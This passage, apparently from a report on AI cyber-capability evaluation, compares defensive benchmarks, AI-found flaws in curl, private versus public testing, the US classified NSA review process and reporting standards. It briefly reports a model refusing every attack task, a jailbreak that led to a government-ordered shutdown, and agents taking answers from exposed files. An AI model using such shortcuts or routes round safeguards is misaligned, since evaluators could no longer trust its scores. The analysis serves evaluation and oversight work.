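Defence is harder to measure than attack, because a program can check instantly whether an attacker has retrieved the flag, but nobody can observe how many breaches a defender has prevented. Even actual breaches are hard to count. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

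Testers therefore measure parts of the defender's job, each of which can fail in two ways. A detection rule can miss an attack or raise so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them. A patch can fail to fix the flaw, or fix it but break the program.

The same success rate also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attackers can tolerate repeated failures because each attempt takes few resources. An agent that breaks into 5% of 1,000 targets has 50 victims, the same number left by a defensive agent that stops 95% of 1,000 attacks.

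### Writing detection rules

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark built at Microsoft. The researchers attacked Linux machines, Microsoft's Azure cloud and its service for running software in containers, and recorded the logs. In each of 50 tasks, the agent gets a description of what to detect, a library of 37 published threat reports, and one to three days of logs that mix the attack with ordinary activity. It must write a database query that picks out the attack, plus a version in Sigma, a general format for detection rules.

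| What earns points | Weight | How it is graded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the relevant threat report | 12.5% | AI judge |
| Naming the attack techniques | 7.5% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Finding the right logs | 10% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| Quality of the final rule | 65% | F1 score for the query, AI judge for the Sigma version |

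The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged events that belong to the attack) with recall (the share of the attack's events that the rule flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an attack leaves 10 events in the logs. A rule that flags all 10 and one harmless event has a precision of 91% and an F1 of 95%. A rule that flags all 10 but also 90 harmless events has a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

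The same false-alarm rate lowers the score more when the logs contain more harmless activity. If a rule wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, it produces one false alarm in a log with 10,000 harmless events, and its F1 is 95%. In a log with 10 million, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reproduce the volume of a real security operation, so a rule that scores well on CTI-REALM could still be unusable in a large company.

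In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the 16 model configurations tested, 0.637 out of 1. Intermediate steps account for 35% of the score, so this doesn't mean that it detected 64% of the attacks. On the final rules alone, Opus 4.6 earned 57% of the available points. The weighting also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third overall but eighth on the quality of its rules. The average score across models was 0.282 on the cloud attacks, which all have several steps, compared with 0.585 on Linux.

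CTI-REALM is meant to test whether an agent can turn threat reports into rules, but when Chakraborty and colleagues took the reports away from five of the models, the quality of their rules fell by only 1 to 7 points out of 100. One task description includes an instruction to look for "shell commands piped to at", a Linux scheduling program, which is most of the answer. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model can write a rule than that it can work out what the rule should look for.

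### Scoring patches

To score a patch, a tester can rerun the attack on the patched program and then check that the program still works normally. The second check is easy to neglect. One CyberGym flaw, for example, lets an image with a too-short block crash the program. A patch that rejected every image would stop the attack but make the program useless, and only a test with an ordinary image would reveal the problem.

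Zhuo and colleagues report that existing patching benchmarks have few such ordinary test cases and cover few types of flaw, which makes high scores on them hard to trust. In early February 2026, the best result they listed for SEC-bench, a public benchmark that includes security patches, was 22.3%. They also listed 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which mostly involves fixing ordinary bugs in short functions. Within weeks, newer results were far ahead of the same list's figures for CVE-Bench and CyberGym, so 22.3% is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

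### Attack and defence in one study

Kassianik and colleagues' cost-aware comparison of Cybench and the BOTS v1 log-searching exercise shows how incident investigation can be scored. The 31 BOTS questions are worth 10,300 points. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. On 23 of the questions, the agent also receives the answers to earlier ones. The agent is told at the start that an attack took place, so the test doesn't measure whether it would raise a false alarm.

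The logs, questions and answers are public, and old enough for models to have seen them in training. The last column below gives each model's score without the logs or any tools, but with the answers to earlier questions.

| Model | Attack (Cybench) | Defence (BOTS v1) | Defence without tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 74.8% |
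| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 83.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 39.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% (refused every task) | 88.4% | 19.9% |

GPT-5.5 scored 18 points higher than Opus 4.8 on attack but 13 points lower on defence. Opus 4.8's defensive points also cost less than half as much as GPT-5.5's. An attack score is therefore a poor substitute for a defence score, even for models from the same generation.

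But the defensive ranking isn't reliable either. Access to the logs added 68 points to Fable 5's score but only 19 to Opus 4.8's, because Opus 4.8 could already answer most of the questions without them. Fable 5's 88.4% is therefore better evidence of investigative skill than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

Extra budget helped GPT-5.5 more on defence than on attack. Spending beyond $0.80 per attempt added 6.9 points to its score on BOTS, which tests defence, and 2.6 points on Cybench, which tests attack. This is an exception to Kassianik and colleagues' argument that extra budget helps attackers more than defenders.

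Safeguards interfere less with defensive tests than with attack tests. The researchers recorded refusals in only 5 of Fable 5's 93 defensive attempts. Outsiders can therefore measure defence on the products customers use, without the special access that attack tests often need.

### A surge in published flaws

Besides public and private tests, there is the record of what AI finds in real software.

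In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations published in the CVE catalogue. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

A better model could produce this rise, but so could more searching:

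flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

The yield per unit of searching rose 3.6-fold by May if the organisations searched no more than before, 1.8-fold if they searched twice as much, and not at all if they searched 3.6 times as much. Even in the last case, the model might have been better, because flaws get harder to find as the easy ones disappear.

Nobody outside these organisations knows which case is closest. The partners may not have paid for their credits, so even their bills might not show how much they searched. Epoch AI concludes that the spike doesn't establish a large jump in the ability to find flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

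The partners' own accounts are favourable but inconclusive. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but its claim also covered OpenAI's models. Both companies had received free credits from Anthropic.

Researchers could separate the two causes with a fairly simple experiment. They would run an older model and Mythos Preview on the same version of the same code with the same budget, and the maintainers would judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

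### One flaw in curl

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes what happened when Anthropic offered the project he leads a scan by Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. It judged three to be false positives, because they described limitations that curl already documents, and one to be an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI's summary counts all four rejected findings as false positives.) The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

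Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and had probably uncovered a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

Later events suggest that many vulnerabilities remained. In late June, the project published 18 in one release, a record according to Stenberg. He had planned to include the Mythos finding, which would leave 17 from other sources. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a claim that the security company AISLE found six of the 18. Some may have reached the team before 6 May, or come from code written since. But if most were in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, the scan missed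 them, which would show that a short list of findings doesn't mean the code is clean. It would still be weak evidence about the model's limits, because this was a single run with an unknown budget.

A later scan shows how much a raw count of reports can overstate the number of vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five, all at low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because the curl team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

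### Small models and the same flaws

AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in showing that Mythos Preview isn't essential. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE isolated the code containing flaws Anthropic had used to showcase the model, then gave it to small or cheap models. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one produced the full chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure.

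AISLE chose the function for the models, so they didn't have to search for it, and told them that it handled data arriving over the network. A critic in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects to these hints, and AISLE replies that its real discoveries are separate from what it calls "toy experiments". Fort says the tests don't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

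In a follow-up test, AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after the fix, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but recognised the fixed version as safe in only 6 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed version.

False alarms like these matter much more in a whole codebase than on one function. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the safe functions raises about 100 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below the two-thirds in AISLE's test, because a freshly patched function closely resembles a vulnerable one, but even a low rate can make the real flaw hard to pick out.

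AISLE's experiment shows that recognising a flaw, once someone has pointed to the right place, was no longer a rare ability by April 2026. It provides little evidence about finding that place among thousands of files or proving that the flaw is real. Fort argues that a well-designed system around a cheap model can do both. AISLE's record gives him some support, since he reports more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects. But AISLE used a range of models for that work, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show what the small models contributed.

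### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | Public | Held by companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of published flaws | The flaw, its severity and the date | The amount of searching, unpublished finds and often the model used |
| Partners' reports on Mythos Preview | Summaries and selected successes | Costs and false alarms |
| Scans of curl | The maintainers' verdicts, and the individual reports for the November scan | The model behind the November scan, and the budgets |
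| AISLE's test of small models | Prompts and full answers | The workings of its commercial system |

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that commercial interests shape what companies publish about the flaws they find. A company gains more from announcing that it found a 27-year-old flaw than from announcing that 40 of its 45 reports weren't vulnerabilities. For curl, the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities is public only because the project's maintainers chose to publish it.

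curl's public list of vulnerabilities names the people who found each flaw and sometimes their employer. One entry, for example, credits "Joshua Rogers (Aisle Research)" without naming a model. An outsider can therefore use the list to compare companies, but not models.

### How publication delay distorts the trend

Organisations usually publish a flaw only when a fix is ready, so a count by publication date lags behind discovery. If discoveries jump from 100 to 300 a month, and organisations publish 30% of them in the same month and the rest in the next, the published count rises from 100 to 160 in the first month and 300 in the second, which makes a sudden jump look gradual. This delay could partly explain the rise from April to May in Epoch AI's count.

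The delay between reporting a flaw and publishing it also makes it harder to credit a particular model. The curl flaw found with Mythos Preview and reported on 6 May was due for publication about seven weeks later. If other organisations took as long, many of the flaws they published in April came from searches that began before Project Glasswing was announced. Companies that control their own releases can move faster, so Mythos Preview could still be the cause. Counts for the most recent months are also incomplete, and Epoch AI expected its totals to grow.

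The curl releases show how misleading publication dates can be:

| Release | Vulnerabilities in curl |
| --- | --- |
| Late June 2026 | 18 |
| Early September 2026 | 9 |
| 14 October 2026 (announced in advance) | 22 |

In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the maintainers, exhausted by the flood of reports, accepted none in July. They also moved the October release forward by a few weeks because of one high-severity flaw. These decisions affected the timing of this record, so its summer drop and later sharp rise are not reliable evidence that AI tools got worse and then improved.

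Severity cut-offs can completely hide a rise in the number of flaws found. Epoch AI's count includes only high-severity and critical flaws, but before October almost everything AI tools had found in curl was of low or medium severity. The same cut-off would have excluded nearly everything from curl's busiest year on record.

Counting flaws by the date they were reported would remove most of the delay. This is now possible for minor flaws in curl, whose maintainers have asked researchers since 26 October to report them in public. Few companies are likely to do the same for serious flaws.

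### When real software can check a test score

A single flaw found in real software can show that a model's benchmark score is too low, provided that the model did the searching itself and the maintainers accepted the flaw as new. If a model scores zero on a discovery benchmark but then finds such a flaw, it has the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure, and the test was too hard or badly run.

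To confirm a high benchmark score, a result from real software has to involve the same skill as the test, so a list of newly discovered flaws doesn't confirm a score for writing exploits. The evaluator also has to report how much code the model searched, how much the search cost, and how many of the model's reports were wrong. Without these figures, a total such as "thousands of flaws" could come from a very capable model or from a mediocre one with a large budget.

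Showing that a score is too high is even harder. A model that finds nothing may be weak, or there may have been nothing to find. The curl scan in May therefore couldn't refute Mythos Preview's benchmark results, most of which concern exploits rather than finding bugs.

Time can settle some of these cases. curl's advisories state which versions each vulnerability affects, so outsiders can work out which of the flaws discovered later were already present on the day of a scan. The scan's recall is then:

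recall = flaws the scan reported ÷ flaws now known to have been in that version

If all 18 flaws published in June were in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, its recall was 1 in 18, or about 6%, and each further flaw found in that code will lower it. Comparing one scan with months of work by many researchers is a demanding test, but it would be equally demanding for two models that scanned the same version on the same budget. Both scans must happen before the flaws are published, because a newer model may have been trained on the advisories.

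## Whether private results can replace public ones

Public cyber benchmarks saturate within months, agents can find some of the answers online, and flaws found in real software are hard to interpret. Testers could use private tests instead, and the US government has moved in that direction with a classified testing process. Whether private results are good enough depends on what people use them for.

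### The case for replacement

Private tasks stay unseen for longer, so models are less likely to have trained on the answers, but this benefit may be smaller than it looks. In Milner and colleagues' audit of public CTFs, agents recalled fewer than 1% of the flags they captured and took far more from exposed files, which private tests can also contain. The audit couldn't count remembered methods, though, so prior exposure may have helped agents more than that figure suggests. Privacy also doesn't prevent saturation, since models solved AISI's Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it.

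Private tests can also be harder. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions "Doing Life", an unreleased AISI range that no model had solved when Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in mid-2026. But public tests can be hard too. When ExploitGym was released publicly, the best model solved fewer than a fifth of its flaws. Secrecy mainly protects the work that goes into building a test. AISI would have had less reason to spend five months on Zero Energy if the answers were going to leak within weeks. Secrecy is essential only for tests on real software with unpatched flaws, because a published solution would give attackers a working exploit.

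Private testers often get to test a model before its release, but this depends on their access to the model, and a tester with early access could also use public tasks. For example, researchers ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and ExploitBench while Anthropic was still restricting who could use it.

The best argument for private testing is that it limits the spread of dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads a public test of exploit writing can train an attack agent on its hundreds of graded problems. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use for each stage of an attack. These concerns are serious for new exploits and detailed findings about the strongest models, but they hardly apply to competition puzzles from 2022 or to facts such as how many attempts the tester allowed.

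All four advantages come from hiding the tasks, hiding some detailed findings or testing early. None requires the owner to hide the scaffold, the token budget or, in most cases, the overall score. Someone could therefore accept all four and still want owners to publish everything except the tasks and the most sensitive results.

### The case against

Outsiders can't find faults like the router fault in Zero Energy if they can't see the tasks. An owner can read full transcripts, which outsiders often can't, and AISI found and disclosed the Zero Energy fault itself. That record is a good reason to trust AISI more than an owner without one. But outsiders learn only about the faults an owner reports, so they can't estimate how many remain.

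Owners also choose what to publish, and that choice can inflate the published score even if every result is genuine. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% on each of five suites, and each measured score has a standard error of 8 points. If the owner publishes only the highest of the five, the published score will be about 9 points too high on average. If the owner did this for every model, the trend would stay roughly the same. But if the owner published the average for one model and the best score for the next, the second would seem about 9 points better even if the two were equally capable.

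Developers can report only their good scores on public benchmarks too, but anyone with suitable access to the model can run those benchmarks and supply the missing scores.

The owner of a private evaluation may also benefit from a high or low score. Hiring an outside tester doesn't fully solve this because, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), AI companies can limit independent testers' access or stop using them. Public scores often come from interested parties too, such as OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench, but a sceptic knows exactly which tasks to rerun to check that result.

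### When a private series stops

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026 and has since resumed them. A halt can be the responsible choice when agents might attack real systems during a test. It also does little harm to a trend if the evaluator later uses the old test conditions to evaluate the models it missed.

If test conditions change during a halt, scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. Suppose a model solves 30% of a suite before a halt, and a model released four months later would solve 50% under the same conditions. If the evaluator has since turned off internet access, and this lowers the score by 8 points, the published result is 42%, and progress appears to be 3 points a month instead of 5. Anyone who uses Anthropic's results from both before and after its halt needs to know whether the tasks, tools and access stayed the same. AISI paused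 some of its cyber tests and now runs them without internet access, so its series has the same problem.

When one tester stops running a public benchmark, another with access to the models can continue, but testing on a private suite can resume only if its owner decides to.

Publication can also stop while testing continues. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The body seems to be CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told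 the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The halt doesn't seem to have covered Chinese models at first, since CAISI published results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after June. If it covered only American models, outsiders lost access to the centre's findings on the strongest models and could see only those on weaker ones. A shortage of staff or money could explain some of the missing results, as the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But if the June report is right that the centre was told to stop publishing, low funding wouldn't explain that instruction.

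### The US classified process

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

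The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise agencies to require a licence for new models.

In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, points out that only sharing a model is voluntary. Whether or not a developer takes part, the NSA can label its model as covered using a benchmark that the developer "can't see or contest".

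A developer might want to contest the label because a model near the threshold can be mislabelled by chance. Suppose the NSA labels any model that solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 48% would get the label about 38% of the time, and one with a rate of 52% would miss it about 31% of the time. If the NSA tested both, it would label only the weaker one about 12% of the time. Repeating the tasks would reduce this error, but a developer who can't see the method wouldn't know whether the NSA had done so.

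Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House then previewed it for selected companies. That group largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned that those developers might have to decide whether to join without knowing what they were joining. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

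### Is the secrecy justified?

The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework's details, according to a Semafor column that defends the secrecy. The writer admits that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence. But he thinks the government has little to hide so far, because private companies know much more about AI safety. He sees the process mainly as a way for the government to learn early about capabilities it could use in attack or defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

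Wanting an early look is a good reason to keep some findings secret, such as a new way to break into a widely used system. The claim that there is little to hide is a weaker reason for secrecy, because if it is true, publishing the framework would reveal little, and tests at such an early stage benefit most from outside criticism.

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but they want it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The column doesn't explain why those would have to stay secret.

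There is one fairly good reason to withhold the exact threshold, which is that a developer could tune a model to score just below it. But the government could keep the number secret and still explain how many times it runs each test, how it handles disputes and which officials take part.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch errors. The director must consult other officials, which helps a little, but they all belong to the same administration. Liu proposes adding research centres funded by the government rather than by developers.

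The NSA's other work adds to this worry, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks could find a strong hacking model useful and have reasons to keep quiet about what the model can do. The NSA also has to protect American systems, which gives it a reason to warn people. Outsiders can't tell which reason would outweigh the other in a particular case.

### What has happened since October 2026

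Outsiders have tried to obtain the framework through Congress and the courts. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it. A month earlier, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for information on the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

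The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House has encouraged companies to arrange more checks of their own. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president that includes internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes a government task force, announced on 4 October, which has 120 days (until the start of February 2027) to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

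In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* don't include publishing the auditors' findings. Without publication, the accord would produce more private results without giving outsiders more to check.

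### What outsiders could check about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. The published evidence about the model's ability came from three testers.

| Evidence | Tester | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | OpenAI | The tasks and grader, but the score only with access to Astra without its safeguards |
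| Two previously unknown flaws found during a test on recent ones | OpenAI | Little, at least until the details of the flaws are public |
| Exploit for a hardened operating system, developed under expert direction | OpenAI | Only whether OpenAI's account is plausible |
| 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios completed | Irregular | How the score compares with other models' |
| 11 solves in 11 completed runs of Zero Energy, after the designation | AISI | The method and the known faults, but not the network itself |

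There is little reason to doubt that Astra is very good at hacking, because AISI and Irregular concluded this from their own tests. Their results also support treating Astra differently from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much worse on CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy.

Outsiders were much less able to check whether OpenAI had set the threshold at the right level. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and decided that Astra had crossed it. Liu criticises the same concentration of roles at the NSA.

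OpenAI's incentives make the designation more believable. A Critical rating brings pressure for stronger safeguards, and customers may dislike a model that refuses more of their requests. But the rating also advertises the model's abilities, which weakens this argument. The argument doesn't support the opposite finding, that a model is below the threshold, because that finding lets a developer release the model with fewer restrictions. Outsiders should want more evidence for a below-threshold finding, but they are likely to hear less about it.

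A government review could provide a second opinion, but outsiders might never learn the result. The executive order doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House still hadn't released the framework for such reviews in September. The NSA could tell the public whether it considers Astra a covered frontier model without revealing any test tasks. If it said no, that wouldn't prove OpenAI wrong, because the two thresholds may differ, but it would raise the question of why they disagreed.

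### Early warning

Private results can replace public ones for early warning, and private tests have already revealed some advances sooner than public ones did. Someone can act on a warning without reproducing the result, but they need to trust the source and be able to tolerate a false alarm.

A warning about encryption in December 2026 shows how this can work. It came from AI companies' private discoveries and not from an evaluation, but the recipients were in much the same position. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. As The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes, they didn't name the affected systems. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

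Defenders could act despite the secrecy. The NSA listed steps for strengthening the government's most sensitive systems and told agencies to isolate and monitor any they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Upgrading encryption was already government policy, so the advice would have been worth following even if the discoveries had been minor. But the secrecy meant that an organisation with hundreds of systems couldn't tell from the statement which to upgrade first.

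The agencies also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders have more reason to be cautious about this reassurance than about the warning, because organisations may leave sensitive data exposed if the reassurance is wrong, whereas a mistaken warning leads them to upgrade sooner than they needed to.

Under the executive order, agencies decide who receives an assessment, so a hospital that receives no warning can't conclude that no dangerous model exists.

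### Comparing developers

A private suite can compare developers well if a neutral owner tests their models under the same conditions and publishes the results. AISI's narrow suite mostly meets this standard. Its tasks are also hidden, so developers can't train models specifically to do well on them.

Private results are less reliable when two models are close. Without the public benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, outsiders would have had much less evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

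Customers can't use the classified process to compare models unless the government publishes its results. Even published results could have large gaps, because developers can choose not to hand over their models, and the Semafor column cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers. Customers and defenders would then learn nothing about strong Chinese models such as GLM-5.3. A "covered" label also wouldn't show how far above the threshold a model was.

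### Public accountability

Private results can't replace public ones when the public needs to judge whether a developer or a government has acted properly, because people outside the organisation must be able to show when it has made a mistake.

The US government restricted two models in June 2026 on the basis of a finding that outsiders couldn't check. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The government lifted the restrictions in full 18 days later, after private negotiations.

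The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department may have been right to act, but customers who lost access couldn't judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown, or whether competing models had the same weakness.

Supporters of classified testing can reasonably reply that democracies oversee plenty of secret work without publishing it. Members of Congress with the right clearances could examine the tests on the public's behalf. This might work for the tasks and the most sensitive results. But it requires the government to keep Congress informed, and in August the five senators who signed the letter were still asking which standards the administration used and which officials made the decisions. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could challenge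 a finding.

The senators requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The testing process could follow the same pattern, with a public account of the rules and decisions and a classified record of the tasks. Cleared overseers could check the classified record, and everyone else could at least see whether the government had followed its own rules.

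## What a report of a cyber evaluation should contain

The owner of a private test can publish a lot about it without revealing the tasks. A detailed standard for this exists, but its first version covers chemistry and biology, not hacking.

### STREAM, a standard from another field

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard applies to system cards and has 28 criteria in six groups:

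- **Threat relevance:** the capability and threat that the test concerns, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number of questions, the answer format, and how people or an AI judge graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budget.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.
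- **Baseline:** how well people did, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A reviewer gives the report 1 point, half a point or none on each criterion. Each criterion sets a minimum for half a point, and a full point usually requires more. For the model version, the minimum includes saying whether the tested version is the one customers will get. If it isn't, a full point also requires an estimate of how much the two versions differ in capability.

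If a system card fully meets 8 of the 20 criteria that apply to a test and partly meets 4, it scores 10 points out of 20. The individual marks are more useful than the total, because leaving out a sample question lowers the total as much as leaving out the model version, although a missing model version can make a result almost meaningless.

A high mark shows only that the developer described the test well. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the description is complete enough for readers to see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues also count only what is in the system card, so a developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from piecing the evidence together from several documents.

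### What three system cards left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but no single test met that many. The best-reported o3 test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

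All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of them included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers.

A report can mislead readers if it omits a test's limitations. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in the o3 system card but didn't explain that it might hide a difference between the models.

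All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the system cards came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues sent their grades to the companies for comment, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. Their results therefore show what developers tend to forget better than they show how today's developers compare.

### Carrying the criteria over to hacking

McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. General guidance on testing covers some of the same topics. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the reporting section recommends that evaluators qualify their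 claims and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages. It also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper does not cover tests of agents, because they raise extra questions about scaffolds, reliability and isolated test environments. A cyber standard has to deal with those questions because most of the cyber tests that matter are tests of agents.

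The following list adapts STREAM to cyber evaluations. The items on traces and known faults have no criterion of their own in STREAM.

| Item | What to report | Error a reader can then catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat addressed | The kind of attacker, the target and the steps of the attack | Treating a puzzle score as evidence about attacks on companies |
| Tasks | How many, of what type, and how the tester chose them | Relying on a small or unusually easy selection |
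| Sample task | One typical task and its solution, with sensitive parts removed | Imagining harder work than the agent actually did |
| Human baseline | Who took part, how many, and their times and success rates | Accepting "expert level" when it rests on one person or a guess |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score is an average or a best result | Comparing one model's best of 16 with another's single try |
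| Token budget | The limit, and how much the agent used | Mistaking an early cut-off for inability |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory, internet access and any human help | Crediting the model with gains that came from the software around it |
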